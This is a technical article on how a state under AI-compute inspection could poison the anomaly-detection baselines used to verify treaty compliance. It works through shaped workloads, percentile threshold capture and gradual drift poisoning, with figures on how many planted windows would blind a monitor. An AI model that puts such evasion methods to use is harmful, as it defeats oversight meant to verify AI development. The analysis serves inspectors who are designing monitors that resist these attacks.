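# Poisoned Baselines in AI Compute Inspection: When the Inspected State Supplies the Calibration Data

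## How a monitor learns what is normal at a data center

Baseline poisoning is a way of cheating an inspection by corrupting the record of normal activity that inspectors use for comparison. It is a particular problem for proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) under which one state would check how another uses its computing hardware, because the inspected state would often supply the recordings that define "normal". No such treaty is in force, but several research groups have worked out how one might operate, and some have begun to test the sensors and software it would need.

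### The treaty and what its inspectors can measure

A simple form of such a treaty caps the training of AI models and leaves inference free. In training, thousands of chips work through a very large body of data and adjust the model's parameters as they go. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes one proposed agreement of this kind, under which states would monitor training above certain amounts of computing and restrict or prohibit it, while inference continued. The amount of computing is an imperfect stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024) devote much of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to ways of showing that a known data center is not hosting a large training run, but they expect better algorithms to make dangerous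 training possible on less hardware, and further work on finished models to create danger too.

The host is the inspected state together with the companies that run its data centers. The inspector is the other treaty party, or an international body that acts for all parties. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call these roles Prover and Verifier. They stress that the host must cooperate because other states cannot reliably learn from outside what a country is computing. The host therefore reports its jobs, and a reported job that the treaty permits is a declared workload. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's task into confirming that the declared uses of large-scale computing obey the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. A monitor that looks for departures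 from normal activity helps mainly with the second task.

Inspectors could in principle read the code on every machine, but states are unlikely to let them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures a government might guard its models and code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues see the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets as the central political obstacle to some agreements. They judge that rules on data center computations cannot be verified today, but probably could be after five years of serious effort. Because of this secrecy, most monitoring proposals use measurements that reveal little about content, such as a chip's power draw, the chip's own readings of memory use and temperature, or the volume of network traffic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that inspectors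 who rely on sensors outside the chip will rarely have fine-grained access to the hardware.

Coarse signals such as power draw still carry information about a workload. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between a high-power phase of computation and a low-power phase of communication, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that this cycle puts a narrow line in the power spectrum. Inference is limited by a chip's computing speed while it reads the user's prompt (prefill), and by how fast it can fetch data from memory while it generates the answer (decode). The pattern that a workload leaves in such measurements is its signature. Monitors score signatures in short stretches called windows, which lasted five to sixty seconds in recent experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may not stay distinct,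 because the two activities are becoming more alike.

### Two kinds of monitor

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Rahman and Tajdari built one from 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work). Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352, while the other 185 ranged from scientific simulation to video rendering and idle chips. They read nine counters once a second and fitted a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees. For each time window, the forest returns a probability that the chip is training, and the user chooses the probability at which to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for covert training would set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company worried about its customers would set it higher. Overall, the classifier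 was right about 98% of the time, but it did much worse on some disguises that were not among the examples it learned from.

Rahman and Tajdari had to invent those disguises themselves. Almost half of their training runs (421) were attempts to make training look like something else. An inspector who relies on a classifier must likewise anticipate what a cheating state would do. Scher and Thiergart add that an inspector would normally collect examples on the inspector's own machines, whereas the host may use different model designs, different software, and perhaps even chips it makes itself. A classifier that is excellent on the inspector's machines can therefore be unreliable on the host's.

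An anomaly detector learns only from permitted work. It uses a baseline, which is a description of what the declared workloads look like, and flags any time window that lies too far from it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built one for a single GPU with a current probe clamped to the chip's power supply, and found no earlier experiment of this type that used signals from outside the chip. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idle time. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to it, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and scores a window as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate that window from the rest.

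An alarm from an anomaly detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. This would make the method nearly useless in ordinary computer security, where legitimate users do new things all the time. A treaty can avoid this problem by requiring the host to declare every workload, so that any undeclared work is an anomaly by rule. An alarm then leads to an inquiry, as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards, and the host may have an innocent explanation.

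An inspector using this method doesn't have to run forbidden workloads to collect examples, or guess how a state would disguise them. The recordings come from the chips under inspection, so the baseline fits the site. Cheating is also harder, because hidden work must resemble a declared workload, not just look unlike training. But recording on site also makes the baseline depend on the host, which supplies both the jobs and the machines and has the strongest motive to distort the baseline.

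### Calibration and its two error rates

Calibration uses recordings to build a working alarm. In Kimpson's experiment, it began with recordings of the declared work. Software cut these into five-second windows and reduced each window to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its strength. Kimpson fitted the baseline to one set of recordings, then used it to score a separate set made on a different day. Windows that looked unlike declared work got high scores. The second set had 340 windows, half decode and half idle.

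The next step is to choose a false-alarm rate, the share of permitted windows that the monitor may wrongly flag. Kimpson chose 5%. The threshold then follows mechanically: sort the 340 scores and place the cut so that the top 5%, or 17 windows, lie above it. If s(x) is the score of window x and α is the chosen false-alarm rate, then

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x) over the calibration windows,

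and the monitor flags any window with s(x) > τ. In this case τ came out at 0.629.

The detection rate is the share of forbidden windows that the monitor flags at that same threshold:

d = (forbidden windows with s(x) > τ) / (all forbidden windows).

Measuring the detection rate requires recordings of forbidden work. Kimpson had recorded training on the same GPU and measured a detection rate of at least 99.9% for every disguise in the experiment. An inspector who has only recordings of permitted work can build the baseline and set the false-alarm rate, but can't measure the detection rate. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors occasionally run known training on the chip and check that the alarm goes off.

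A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed training. Even a low false-alarm rate can be unworkable because the windows are so short. A day holds 17,280 five-second windows, so at a 5% rate a single chip would generate 864 false flags a day, and a hall of 10,000 chips would generate more than eight million. To deal with this, Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows, and it went off once in 8.8 hours of declared work.

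The resulting false-alarm rate can differ a good deal from the one the inspector asked for. On another day's recordings, Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones, far below the 5% target. Idle time in the calibration set had scored higher than decode and so determined the threshold almost entirely. The experiment was honest and the discrepancy did no harm, but it shows how much the threshold depends on whichever permitted recordings look most unusual. Under a treaty, the host would supply those recordings.

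Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad set of recordings can fail. In a loud failure, the recordings omit a declared workload, so the monitor raises alarms whenever the host runs it. The inspector notices and can correct the recordings. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so the inspector sees nothing wrong. A host that deliberately corrupts the baseline wants a silent failure, and an inspector who judges a monitor by how rarely it raises alarms will not catch it.

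### Scher and Thiergart's proposal

Kimpson tested an idea from Scher and Thiergart, who call it "signatures of high-level chip measures". The host runs its most common permitted workloads, typically inference on its popular models, while inspectors with temporary access to the code confirm that the machines are running them. During the visit the inspectors record power draw, network activity or other agreed signals, and fit a classifier to the readings. After their access to the code ends, they monitor only the signals.

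As long as the readings stay close to an approved signature, the inspectors don't need to see any code. If the readings differ significantly from what the inspectors expect, or if the host's usual workloads change, the inspectors review the code again and decide whether the host has broken the treaty or the classifier needs an update. Every new type of workload with its own signature requires another review. The device, which Scher and Thiergart call a classifier, works in practice as an anomaly detector because it tests how close the readings are to an approved signature, and Kimpson implemented it as one.

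The main reason given for the procedure is that the alternative is weak. Suppose chips run at 40% of capacity during training and at 20% during inference. A state could slow its training until the chips showed 20%, and the run would then need twice as much time or twice as many chips. A government willing to break a treaty might well accept the delay or the extra chips. Signatures from the host's own machines make this evasion harder, because the slowed run would also have to match the pattern of a particular approved job. The inspector also doesn't have to apply signatures from one set of machines to another, since the examples come from the production system and carry labels that an inspector has checked.

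Scher and Thiergart also argue that the procedure exposes less than permanent access to code would. Signals such as power draw probably depend very little on the topic, so a model answering questions about sports should produce much the same signals as when it answers questions about cybersecurity. The host could therefore show inspectors the code with harmless inputs and keep the sensitive inputs to itself. Inspectors who had seen secrets could live on site with restricted contact with home. If AI development is moving quickly, their knowledge might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

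They rate the scheme as highly feasible, with less than two years of development. Their confidence rests partly on earlier studies that identified workloads from high-level measurements, but they acknowledge that nobody in those studies was trying to hide anything. They also leave several practical questions open, including how finely to define a workload. For example, inference with the same model on 128 chips and on 16 chips might share one signature or need two.

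They are less sure that inspectors can confirm which code is really run, and the rest of the method depends on this step. They write that it could be difficult, and that they do not know how much access would be enough. This doubt deserves more than a brief mention, because elsewhere in the same report they assume an adversary with the resources of a state, able to run arbitrary code on its chips and to imitate one activity with another. Such an adversary could do the same during the calibration visit. If the inspectors read one program while the chips execute another, the readings still come from the right machines and look like good data, but they are mislabeled, and the classifier learns to approve what it should have caught. Rerunning the recorded job on hardware that the inspectors trust would be an independent check, but that hardware would have to be built.

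### Poisoning and evasion

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage at which they happen. Here the system is the monitor, so the training stage is the monitor's own training, not the AI training that the treaty restricts. Poisoning happens during the training stage, when an attacker who controls some of the data inserts or alters examples. A host does this if it arranges the calibration recordings so that a later training run will score as normal. Evasion happens once the model is in use, when an attacker alters the inputs it receives, for example by slowing down a training run to slip past the finished monitor.

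In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, the host disguises a run by slowing it, which doubles the time it takes. With a poisoned baseline, the host may be able to do much of the work during the calibration visit and disguise the later run less. The defenses also differ. Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises and retrained the classifier on them over five rounds, and detection improved each time. Such retraining helps little if the examples of permitted work are themselves false.

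Vassilev and colleagues also list the capabilities an attacker may have, and a treaty host has an unusual number of them. It controls the training data, since it supplies the recordings, and the testing data, since it runs the chips afterwards. According to the taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that needs both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern to trigger a wrong answer. The list also includes a "label limit", which describes an attacker who can supply examples but cannot falsify their labels. The code access in Scher and Thiergart's proposal is in effect an attempt to impose that limit on the host. Even where it succeeds, the host may still choose which correctly labeled examples to supply.

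In NIST's definition of data poisoning, the attacker controls a subset of the training data. But when inspectors build a baseline only from the host's jobs on the host's chips, the fraction of the data that the host controls, or host share, can reach 100%. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that anomaly detection in general needs very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and that trying to achieve both at once leaves models more open to attack.

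In practice, the host decides which jobs count as its common workloads and how to run them. It also owns the machines and assigns jobs to them. It has a lot of control over when calibration happens, because it can introduce a new workload at any time, which brings the inspectors back to recalibrate. Some recalibration will be necessary even with an honest host. A baseline that Kimpson built from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged on average 29% of the decode windows from other days.

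How much control the operator has over the telemetry depends on the instrument. The host controls the software that reads a chip's own counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that an operator can fake these readings or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also considers chips that a well-resourced adversary has modified. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on hardware protections that would stop the host from altering the counters or feeding the monitor invented data. The inspector can avoid forged counters by using its own current probe. But in Kimpson's setup, the operator cannot touch the probe and still controls all the software on the GPU, so it can decide what goes into the baseline.

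## Cheating on the first calibration

A host can corrupt a first baseline in two ways. It can declare one job and run another while the inspectors record, so that the recording carries a false label. It can also run exactly the job it declares, but use a shaped workload, which is a job chosen or run so that its readings resemble those of work the treaty forbids. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes a similar distinction in machine learning between label-flipping attacks, which alter only the labels of the examples, and clean-label attacks, which alter only their content. Clean-label attacks are only a loose match for shaped workloads, because they tamper with the data, whereas a shaped workload leaves both the probe's recording and the host's declaration accurate.

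### A true label can still mislead

Suppose a treaty caps the amount of computing a training run may use. While the inspectors are on site, the host mostly runs inference but also runs a small fine-tuning job, which adjusts a finished model on a modest amount of new data. The host declares the job, which is under the cap. The inspectors read the code, rerun the job on hardware they trust, and get the same result. They correctly add the recording to the baseline as permitted work. But fine-tuning is a form of training, and the chips doing it can go through much the same cycle of computation and communication as chips in a forbidden run. When the host starts a covert run months later, the monitor has already learned to treat that pattern as permitted.

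If the host had declared inference while it was fine-tuning, either check would have exposed the false declaration, and the inspectors could have reported a breach. In the case above there is no breach, and an honest laboratory that fine-tunes its models would produce the same recordings, so the data don't reveal the host's intent. The inspectors can't just discard the recordings, because the monitor would then raise an alarm whenever the host did something the treaty allows.

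The temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart recommend can at best remedy false labels, and it does nothing about shaped workloads. Their report's proposal for compute accounting helps more. It requires the host to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. An inspector could count any permitted job that looks like training as unverified, whatever its label, and demand some other proof for those hours. The monitor would then no longer save any work on those jobs.

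### Center, spread and rare categories

Either false labels or shaped workloads can shift the center of the detector's baseline, widen the spread around that center, or add a rare category of permitted work that resembles training.

A simple monitor makes the sizes clear. Suppose it reduces each window to one score, and that higher scores look more like training. Honest work has a mean score of 60 with a standard deviation of 4. Covert training has a mean of 75, also with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve. The inspector wants a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, the threshold is

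τ = 60 + 2.33 × 4 = 69.3,

and about 92% of training windows score above it. Now suppose the host varies its jobs during calibration, so that the mean stays at 60 but the standard deviation doubles to 8. The threshold becomes

τ = 60 + 2.33 × 8 = 78.6,

and detection falls to about 18%. The covert training is exactly what it was before, and the host has not had to slow it down or disguise it.

Shifting the mean takes a larger visible change for the same result. If the host raises the mean by 5 points without changing the spread, the threshold rises to 74.3 and detection falls to about 57%. To reduce detection to 18%, the host would have to raise the mean by more than 9 points. An inspector who knows roughly how similar facilities behave might notice that, whereas doubling the spread leaves the mean unchanged.

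A widened baseline leaves a trace if the host goes back to its ordinary work after the visit, because the monitor then flags fewer than two permitted windows in a million instead of the intended 1%. For a single chip scored in five-second windows, that means roughly one flag every five weeks instead of about 173 a day. But a low flag rate is weak evidence of cheating, since Kimpson's monitor, which nobody had poisoned, also flagged far fewer windows than its setting implied. The host can also erase the trace by running the varied jobs from time to time.

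A rare category barely changes the mean or standard deviation. If 2% of the calibration windows score about 80 and the rest are unchanged, the mean rises from 60 to 60.4 and the standard deviation from 4 to about 4.9. A threshold computed from the mean and standard deviation would rise to about 71.8 and still catch 79% of training. A threshold set by percentile, as in Kimpson's experiment, would jump to about 80 and catch 11%.

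The planted category has to resemble the work the host means to hide. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this on an image classifier with a hidden backdoor. Its detector compared new inputs with a trusted reference set, which the experimenters deliberately contaminated. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attack input above a random clean one. When 5% of the reference set carried the same backdoor trigger as the attack, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. When the 5% carried a different trigger, it stayed at 0.997. If power signatures behave similarly, the host must know at calibration what its later training run will look like, which is easy if the run starts next month but harder if it starts in three years on new software.

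### How few windows set the threshold

A percentile threshold is simple to attack because it depends only on the highest scores. With n calibration windows and a false-alarm rate α, αn scores lie above the threshold. Suppose the host plants k of the n windows, all scoring higher than any honest one. If k is at most αn, the threshold is still an honest score, but only αn − k honest scores lie above it. If k exceeds αn, the threshold is a planted score, so the host controls its value.

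With 10,000 windows and a 1% false-alarm rate, 100 scores lie above the threshold. If the host plants 50 high-scoring windows, the threshold in the example rises from 69.3 to 70.3 and detection falls from 92% to 88%. With 100 planted windows, the threshold is the highest honest score. With 101, the host can raise the threshold to any score it can produce with a permitted job. Those 101 five-second windows take less than nine minutes on one chip. Kimpson's calibration set had 340 windows and a 5% rate, so 18 planted windows, or 90 seconds, would have given the host the same control.

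Recording for longer doesn't raise the limit, because the limit is a share of the data, not a number of windows. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) makes the more general point that the shifts contamination causes may persist however large the sample grows. An inspector who watches thousands of chips has good reason to want a low false-alarm rate, but each reduction lets the host control the threshold by poisoning a smaller share of the data. At a rate of 0.1%, the host needs only 11 windows out of 10,000.

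A host that controls somewhat more than α of the windows still can't be stopped by a cleverer rule that uses the same data. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a ceiling by comparing two situations. In one, a share π of the readings is unusual because honest activity has changed. In the other, the same share is unusual because it comes from an attack, and the attack's readings are distributed exactly like the most unusual honest ones. The two sets of readings are identical, so any rule that works without labels must treat them identically. If it keeps its false-alarm promise in the honest case, its detection rate in the other can be no higher than

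κ = α / (π + α(1 − π)).

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the ceiling is about 50% when π is 1% and about 17% when π is 5%. Correct labels would break the tie, and an inspector can hope to get them where the original labels are false. But a shaped workload is already correctly labeled "permitted", so the label leaves the inspector no better off than Balachandran's rule without labels.

### What conformal prediction can and cannot guarantee

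The most relevant body of research concerns conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold from held-out examples and come with a guarantee about the error rate. For a new window with score s, the method computes

p = (1 + number of calibration windows scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

and flags the window if p is at most α. If calibration windows and later permitted windows are alike, in the sense that shuffling them together would change nothing, a permitted window triggers an alarm with probability no higher than α. Kimpson's threshold works almost the same way. The guarantee concerns false alarms only; the method promises nothing about how much forbidden work it will catch.

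For this reason a widened baseline can leave the guarantee intact. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied detectors whose "normal" examples included some outliers. They showed that

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of clean and contaminating examples and F is the average share of contaminating examples that score no higher than the threshold. If most of the contaminating examples score above the threshold, F is small and the method raises fewer false alarms than it promised. Statisticians call that conservative and count it as safe. An inspector should read it as the monitor going blind.

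Bashari and colleagues measured the loss in detection on six image datasets, contaminating both the data that trained the detector and the data that set its threshold. With a 1% false-alarm target, a detector calibrated on clean data caught 1.17 times as many outliers as the contaminated one at 1% contamination, 1.55 times as many at 3%, and 1.96 times as many at 5%. With a 3% target, the ratios fell to 1.06, 1.24 and 1.45. This fits the percentile limit, since contamination hurts most when it exceeds the false-alarm rate. Their outliers came from ordinary datasets and were not chosen by an adversary, so a host that picked its windows to weaken the detector would probably do more damage.

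They also found a repair that takes little work. A person checked the 50 highest-scoring calibration examples and removed the true outliers, which recovered all of the lost detection at 1% contamination and most of it at 5%. Inspectors could do the same by rerunning the strangest recordings, which would expose a false label, but only if the sampling rules let them choose which recordings to rerun. A shaped workload would pass the check and go back into the calibration set.

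Published attacks on conformal prediction differ in which data the attacker can access. Most of the papers study classifiers that return a set of possible labels for each image and guarantee that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For a treaty monitor, adding a wrong label to the set corresponds to accepting a forbidden window as permitted, and removing the right label corresponds to a false alarm.

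*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that altered between 0.5% and 8% of the classifier's training data but left all labels correct and the calibration examples clean. Altering 2% shrank the label sets for the targeted images by about half, and in other experiments the attack made the sets larger. Overall coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, stayed close to its normal value, so a check of the error rate would have found nothing wrong. Three existing defenses reduced the shrinkage only from 46% to between 34% and 39%.

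Getting access to the calibration data is easier still. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) let an attacker change the labels of one or two examples in a calibration set of 100 to 150. Coverage fell from 89.7% to 87.2% with one change and to 85.9% with two. Their defense assumes that at most k examples have changed and loosens the threshold to allow for the worst effect those changes could have had. This brought coverage back to 90%.

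But it protects against the wrong error for a treaty. It assumes an attacker who wants the system to reject things it should accept, so it accepts more. The correction that *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* cites errs in the same direction. If a share δ of the data is contaminated, the user replaces α with α(1 − δ), which raises the threshold further. An inspector would instead have to choose the lowest threshold consistent with k planted windows. In the example with 10,000 windows, guarding against 100 planted ones means discarding the top 100 scores and flagging 1% of the rest. If the host was honest, the false-alarm rate almost doubles, to about 2%.

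Zargarbashi and colleagues also considered an attacker who could change every calibration image, as long as each change stayed within a fixed distance of the original. Their guarantee still held, but the prediction sets grew to an average of 3.2 labels out of ten, and to 7.3 at about double the distance. A defense can therefore work even when the host controls all the calibration data, if something limits the size of each change. In a data center inspection, however, there is no original recording to measure that distance from.

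Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect prediction sets against both added and removed labels. They split 1,000 calibration images into 22 groups, set a separate threshold from each, and decide which labels to accept by a vote across the groups. One poisoned image can corrupt only one group. With 15 poisoned images, 1.5% of the calibration data, they could guarantee that an attacker had added no label to 87% of the sets. With four, they could guarantee that the attacker had removed no label from 93%. The guarantees weakened sharply when the attacker could also poison the training data. With three poisoned examples in the training data and three in the calibration data, they could rule out removals for only about 31% of the sets.

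Their voting rule required at least 18 of the 22 groups to accept a label, so 18 well-placed images would defeat it. More groups would help, but each needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate that means 99 windows a group, so 10,000 windows make 101 groups. In the worst case, 101 planted windows reach every group, the same number needed to capture a single threshold. With voting, the host has to place its windows more carefully, but the limit on the planted share is still not much above α.

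Research on poisoning monitors of physical equipment usually assumes an attacker with less control over the data than a treaty host would have. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies detectors that learn only from normal operation, as a treaty monitor would. Its attacker adds attack records to the normal training data or alters normal records already stored there, but the calibration and test data stay clean. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may be optimistic where corruption spreads beyond the training data. A host under inspection would supply both the data used to fit the baseline and the data used to set the threshold.

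### Medians and trimmed means

Statisticians have long known how to limit the influence of a few extreme values. Such values can shift a mean by any amount, but they hardly move a median. Trimmed means, which drop the most extreme values before averaging, offer similar protection.

The reply is right when the host controls a small part of the data. Suppose the same monitor uses the median instead of the mean, and measures the spread as the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 so that it equals the standard deviation for a bell curve. The host then plants windows that all score 80.

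| Share of windows planted | Percentile threshold | Detection rate | Median-based threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.3 | 92% | 69.3 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 70.3 | 88% | 69.4 | 92% |
| 2% | 80.0 | 11% | 69.6 | 91% |
| 10% | 80.0 | 11% | 71.2 | 83% |
| 25% | 80.0 | 11% | 76.3 | 37% |
| 40% | 80.0 | 11% | 90.7 | under 1% |

The median-based rule withstands contamination that gives the host full control of the percentile threshold. But it fails well before contamination reaches 50%, the point at which the host controls the median, and at 40% it does worse than the percentile rule.

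Even at 2%, the median's protection against planted activity brings more false alarms, because a median ignores rare activity whether it is planted or genuine. If an honest host spends 2% of its time on unusual permitted work that scores 80, the median-based monitor flags nearly all of it, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to almost 3%. Trimming also raises false alarms. When Bashari and colleagues discarded as many of the highest-scoring calibration examples as there were true outliers, the false-alarm rate rose from its 1% target to 1.7% at 1% contamination and to 3.6% at 5%. Even these results required knowing the true number of outliers.

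These methods also assume that most of the data is honest, but when the inspected state supplies every recording, all of it may be dishonest. If the host doubles the spread of all its windows, the median is still 60, the robust estimate of the spread is 8, and the threshold is 78.6, as before. The estimate accurately describes the data, but the host chose what data to produce.

A better estimator cannot make up for the lack of an honest majority. In an example from *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), only a share γ of the data is honest, and an adversary arranges the rest so that the whole set contains about 1/γ separate clusters, any of which could be the real one. If one calibration window in five is honest, the inspector could face five equally plausible baselines. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), the learner returns a short list of answers, one of which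 is close to the truth, or uses a small amount of verified data to choose among them. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods produced lists too inaccurate for that choice to give a good final answer, a problem the paper aims to fix.

In the experiments in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), which combined data from many suppliers, a fairly small clean dataset was enough to protect the result even when more than half of the remaining data was corrupt. A treaty monitor would still need a minimum number of verified examples. When Bashari and colleagues calibrated with only 50 checked examples, they detected nothing at a 1% false-alarm target, because the p-value could never fall below 1/51. Meeting that target requires at least 99 examples.

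All of this work also assumes a true distribution that the corrupted examples obscure. That is reasonable for images of cats or records of card payments. But a data center's normal activity is whatever its owner decides to run, so a host that shapes its workloads changes the distribution the inspector is trying to estimate. Verifying the host's recordings wouldn't expose this, because the shaped jobs really ran. The inspector needs to know what such a facility would run if nobody were calibrating a monitor on it, and the host's recordings can't show that.

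## How far a baseline can be moved slowly

Even if the host does not tamper with the first calibration, the baseline soon goes out of date. Operators replace chips, update drivers and serving software, and switch to new models, and each change alters the signature of permitted work. Signatures also vary from day to day without such changes, as Kimpson's decode recordings showed. Another code review, as Scher and Thiergart propose, may be practical for a new model, but hardly for every small shift between visits. It is easier to let the monitor update itself by adding each window it accepts to the baseline data.

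A monitor that updates its baseline from new data is open to drift poisoning. The host runs permitted work whose signature is slightly closer than usual to that of forbidden work, but still normal enough to pass. The baseline shifts a little toward the forbidden signature, so the next batch of work can go a little further. No monitoring window raises an alarm and the host doesn't need to mislabel any records, yet after enough steps the monitor accepts the forbidden work. How fast and how far the host can move the baseline depends on how much old data the monitor keeps and who supplies the new data.

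### A center and a radius

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out both for one of the simplest anomaly detectors. They studied a detector that watches network traffic while an intruder sends it misleading requests, but the mathematics applies equally to chip signatures.

Treat each window as a point in space, with one coordinate for each feature that the monitor measures. Kimpson's windows would be points in 25 dimensions. The baseline is the center of the n windows learned so far,

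c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and the monitor flags any new window x that lies further from the center than a radius r:

‖x − c‖ > r.

The radius stays fixed while the monitor runs. Kloft and Laskov argue that operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and that a self-updating radius would give an attacker a second thing to poison. Their analysis therefore covers only movement of the center, not the wider spread that a host can create during calibration. They also assume that the first n windows are honest.

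When the monitor flags a window, it discards it. When it accepts one, it recomputes the center. A monitor with unlimited memory keeps everything it has ever accepted, so the i-th new window moves the center to

c + (x − c) / (n + i).

A monitor with a fixed memory holds n windows and drops an old one for each one it adds, which moves the center to

c + (x − x_old) / n.

Kloft and Laskov consider several ways to choose what to drop. The easiest to analyze subtracts the current average instead of a particular old window, so x_old = c.

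Self-updating works only for gradual change. If new chips push the honest signature outside the radius all at once, the monitor rejects every window, so the center doesn't move and the inspectors have to come back and recalibrate.

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by displacement, D, the distance the center has moved toward the forbidden signature divided by the radius. A signature that starts three radii from the center is two radii outside the edge, so the monitor accepts it once D reaches 2. In the single-score example used for the first calibration, the threshold was 9.3 points above the honest mean and the average training window was 15 points above that mean. The average training window was therefore 5.7 points outside the edge, and a displacement of 0.61 (5.7 divided by 9.3) would let half of the training windows through.

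### Unlimited memory and fixed memory

In both cases, the attacker's best move is to plant a window exactly at the edge of what the monitor accepts, on the straight line from the center to the forbidden signature. The monitor would reject a window further out, and one closer in or off to one side would move the center less far toward the signature.

With unlimited memory, the i-th planted window is r away from the center and moves it by r/(n + i). The displacement after i planted windows is the sum of these steps:

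D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Each planted window shifts the baseline less than the one before, because the monitor averages it with more old data. To move the baseline a distance D, the attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) windows, a number that grows exponentially with D.

Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis of this detector to Nelson's master's thesis of 2005 and a paper by Nelson and Joseph the next year. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that he and his colleagues had built a detector for email viruses without considering that its training data might be malicious, and that this oversight led him to the problem. He also worked out what happens when the monitor retrains only T times during the attack. Dividing the planted windows among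 the retrainings turns out to be the same problem as stacking blocks so that they overhang a ledge as far as possible. The attacker then needs at least

n(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − n

windows. With 10,000 initial windows and a target displacement of 2, that comes to about 79,200 if the monitor retrains monthly for a year, and 150,000 if it retrains quarterly. If it retrains only twice, no number is enough, because the center moves less than one radius each time.

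Fixed memory removes most of this protection. When the monitor subtracts the current average for each window it adds, every planted window moves the center by r/n, however many came before it, so

D = i/n.

The attacker's effort now grows in proportion to the distance. This also holds on average if the monitor drops windows at random. The table gives the effort for n = 10,000, assuming the monitor records one 30-second window at a time and updates after each.

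| Displacement | Fixed memory | Time | Unlimited memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 6,100 windows | 2 days | 8,400 windows | 3 days |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.5 days | 17,200 | 6 days |
| 2 | 20,000 | 7 days | 63,900 | 22 days |
| 5 | 50,000 | 17 days | 1.47 million | 17 months |

Unlimited memory greatly slows a long drift but barely slows a short one. Drift also takes less time if the monitor pools many chips into one baseline. With a thousand chips reporting at once, 20,000 windows take ten minutes and 63,900 take about half an hour.

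Inspectors would probably not want unlimited memory anyway. Nelson concedes that the detector adapts less to legitimate change as its data accumulates, which makes it considerably less useful. If a software update shifts a chip's honest signature by half a radius after a year of monitoring, it would take nine more years of data for the monitor to absorb 90% of the shift. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise. Doubling the memory size n doubles the host's effort, but also the time the monitor takes to follow an honest change.

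The most natural fixed-memory rule, which keeps the latest 10,000 windows and drops the oldest, is weaker than the table suggests. Kloft and Laskov treat it much like the other rules, but their update formula implies a faster drift. The rule drops the original honest windows first, and because these lie behind the moving center, each replacement shifts the average by more than r/n. The displacement is 1.72 after 10,000 planted windows and reaches 2 after about 11,600, or four days.

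Dropping the stored window most similar to the new one preserves variety, but an attacker can still move the center. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on this rule with a memory of 100 points and 500 planted ones, and the center moved in proportion to the number of planted points. It moved about as slowly as under unlimited memory when there were few features, but faster than when the monitor subtracted the average when there were many.

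### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These figures assume that every new window comes from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov call this "too pessimistic", because a working detector normally receives honest data as well, and Nelson called the same assumption in his own model unrealistic. Kloft and Laskov therefore let the attacker supply only a share ν of the new windows. The rest are honest windows scattered around the original center.

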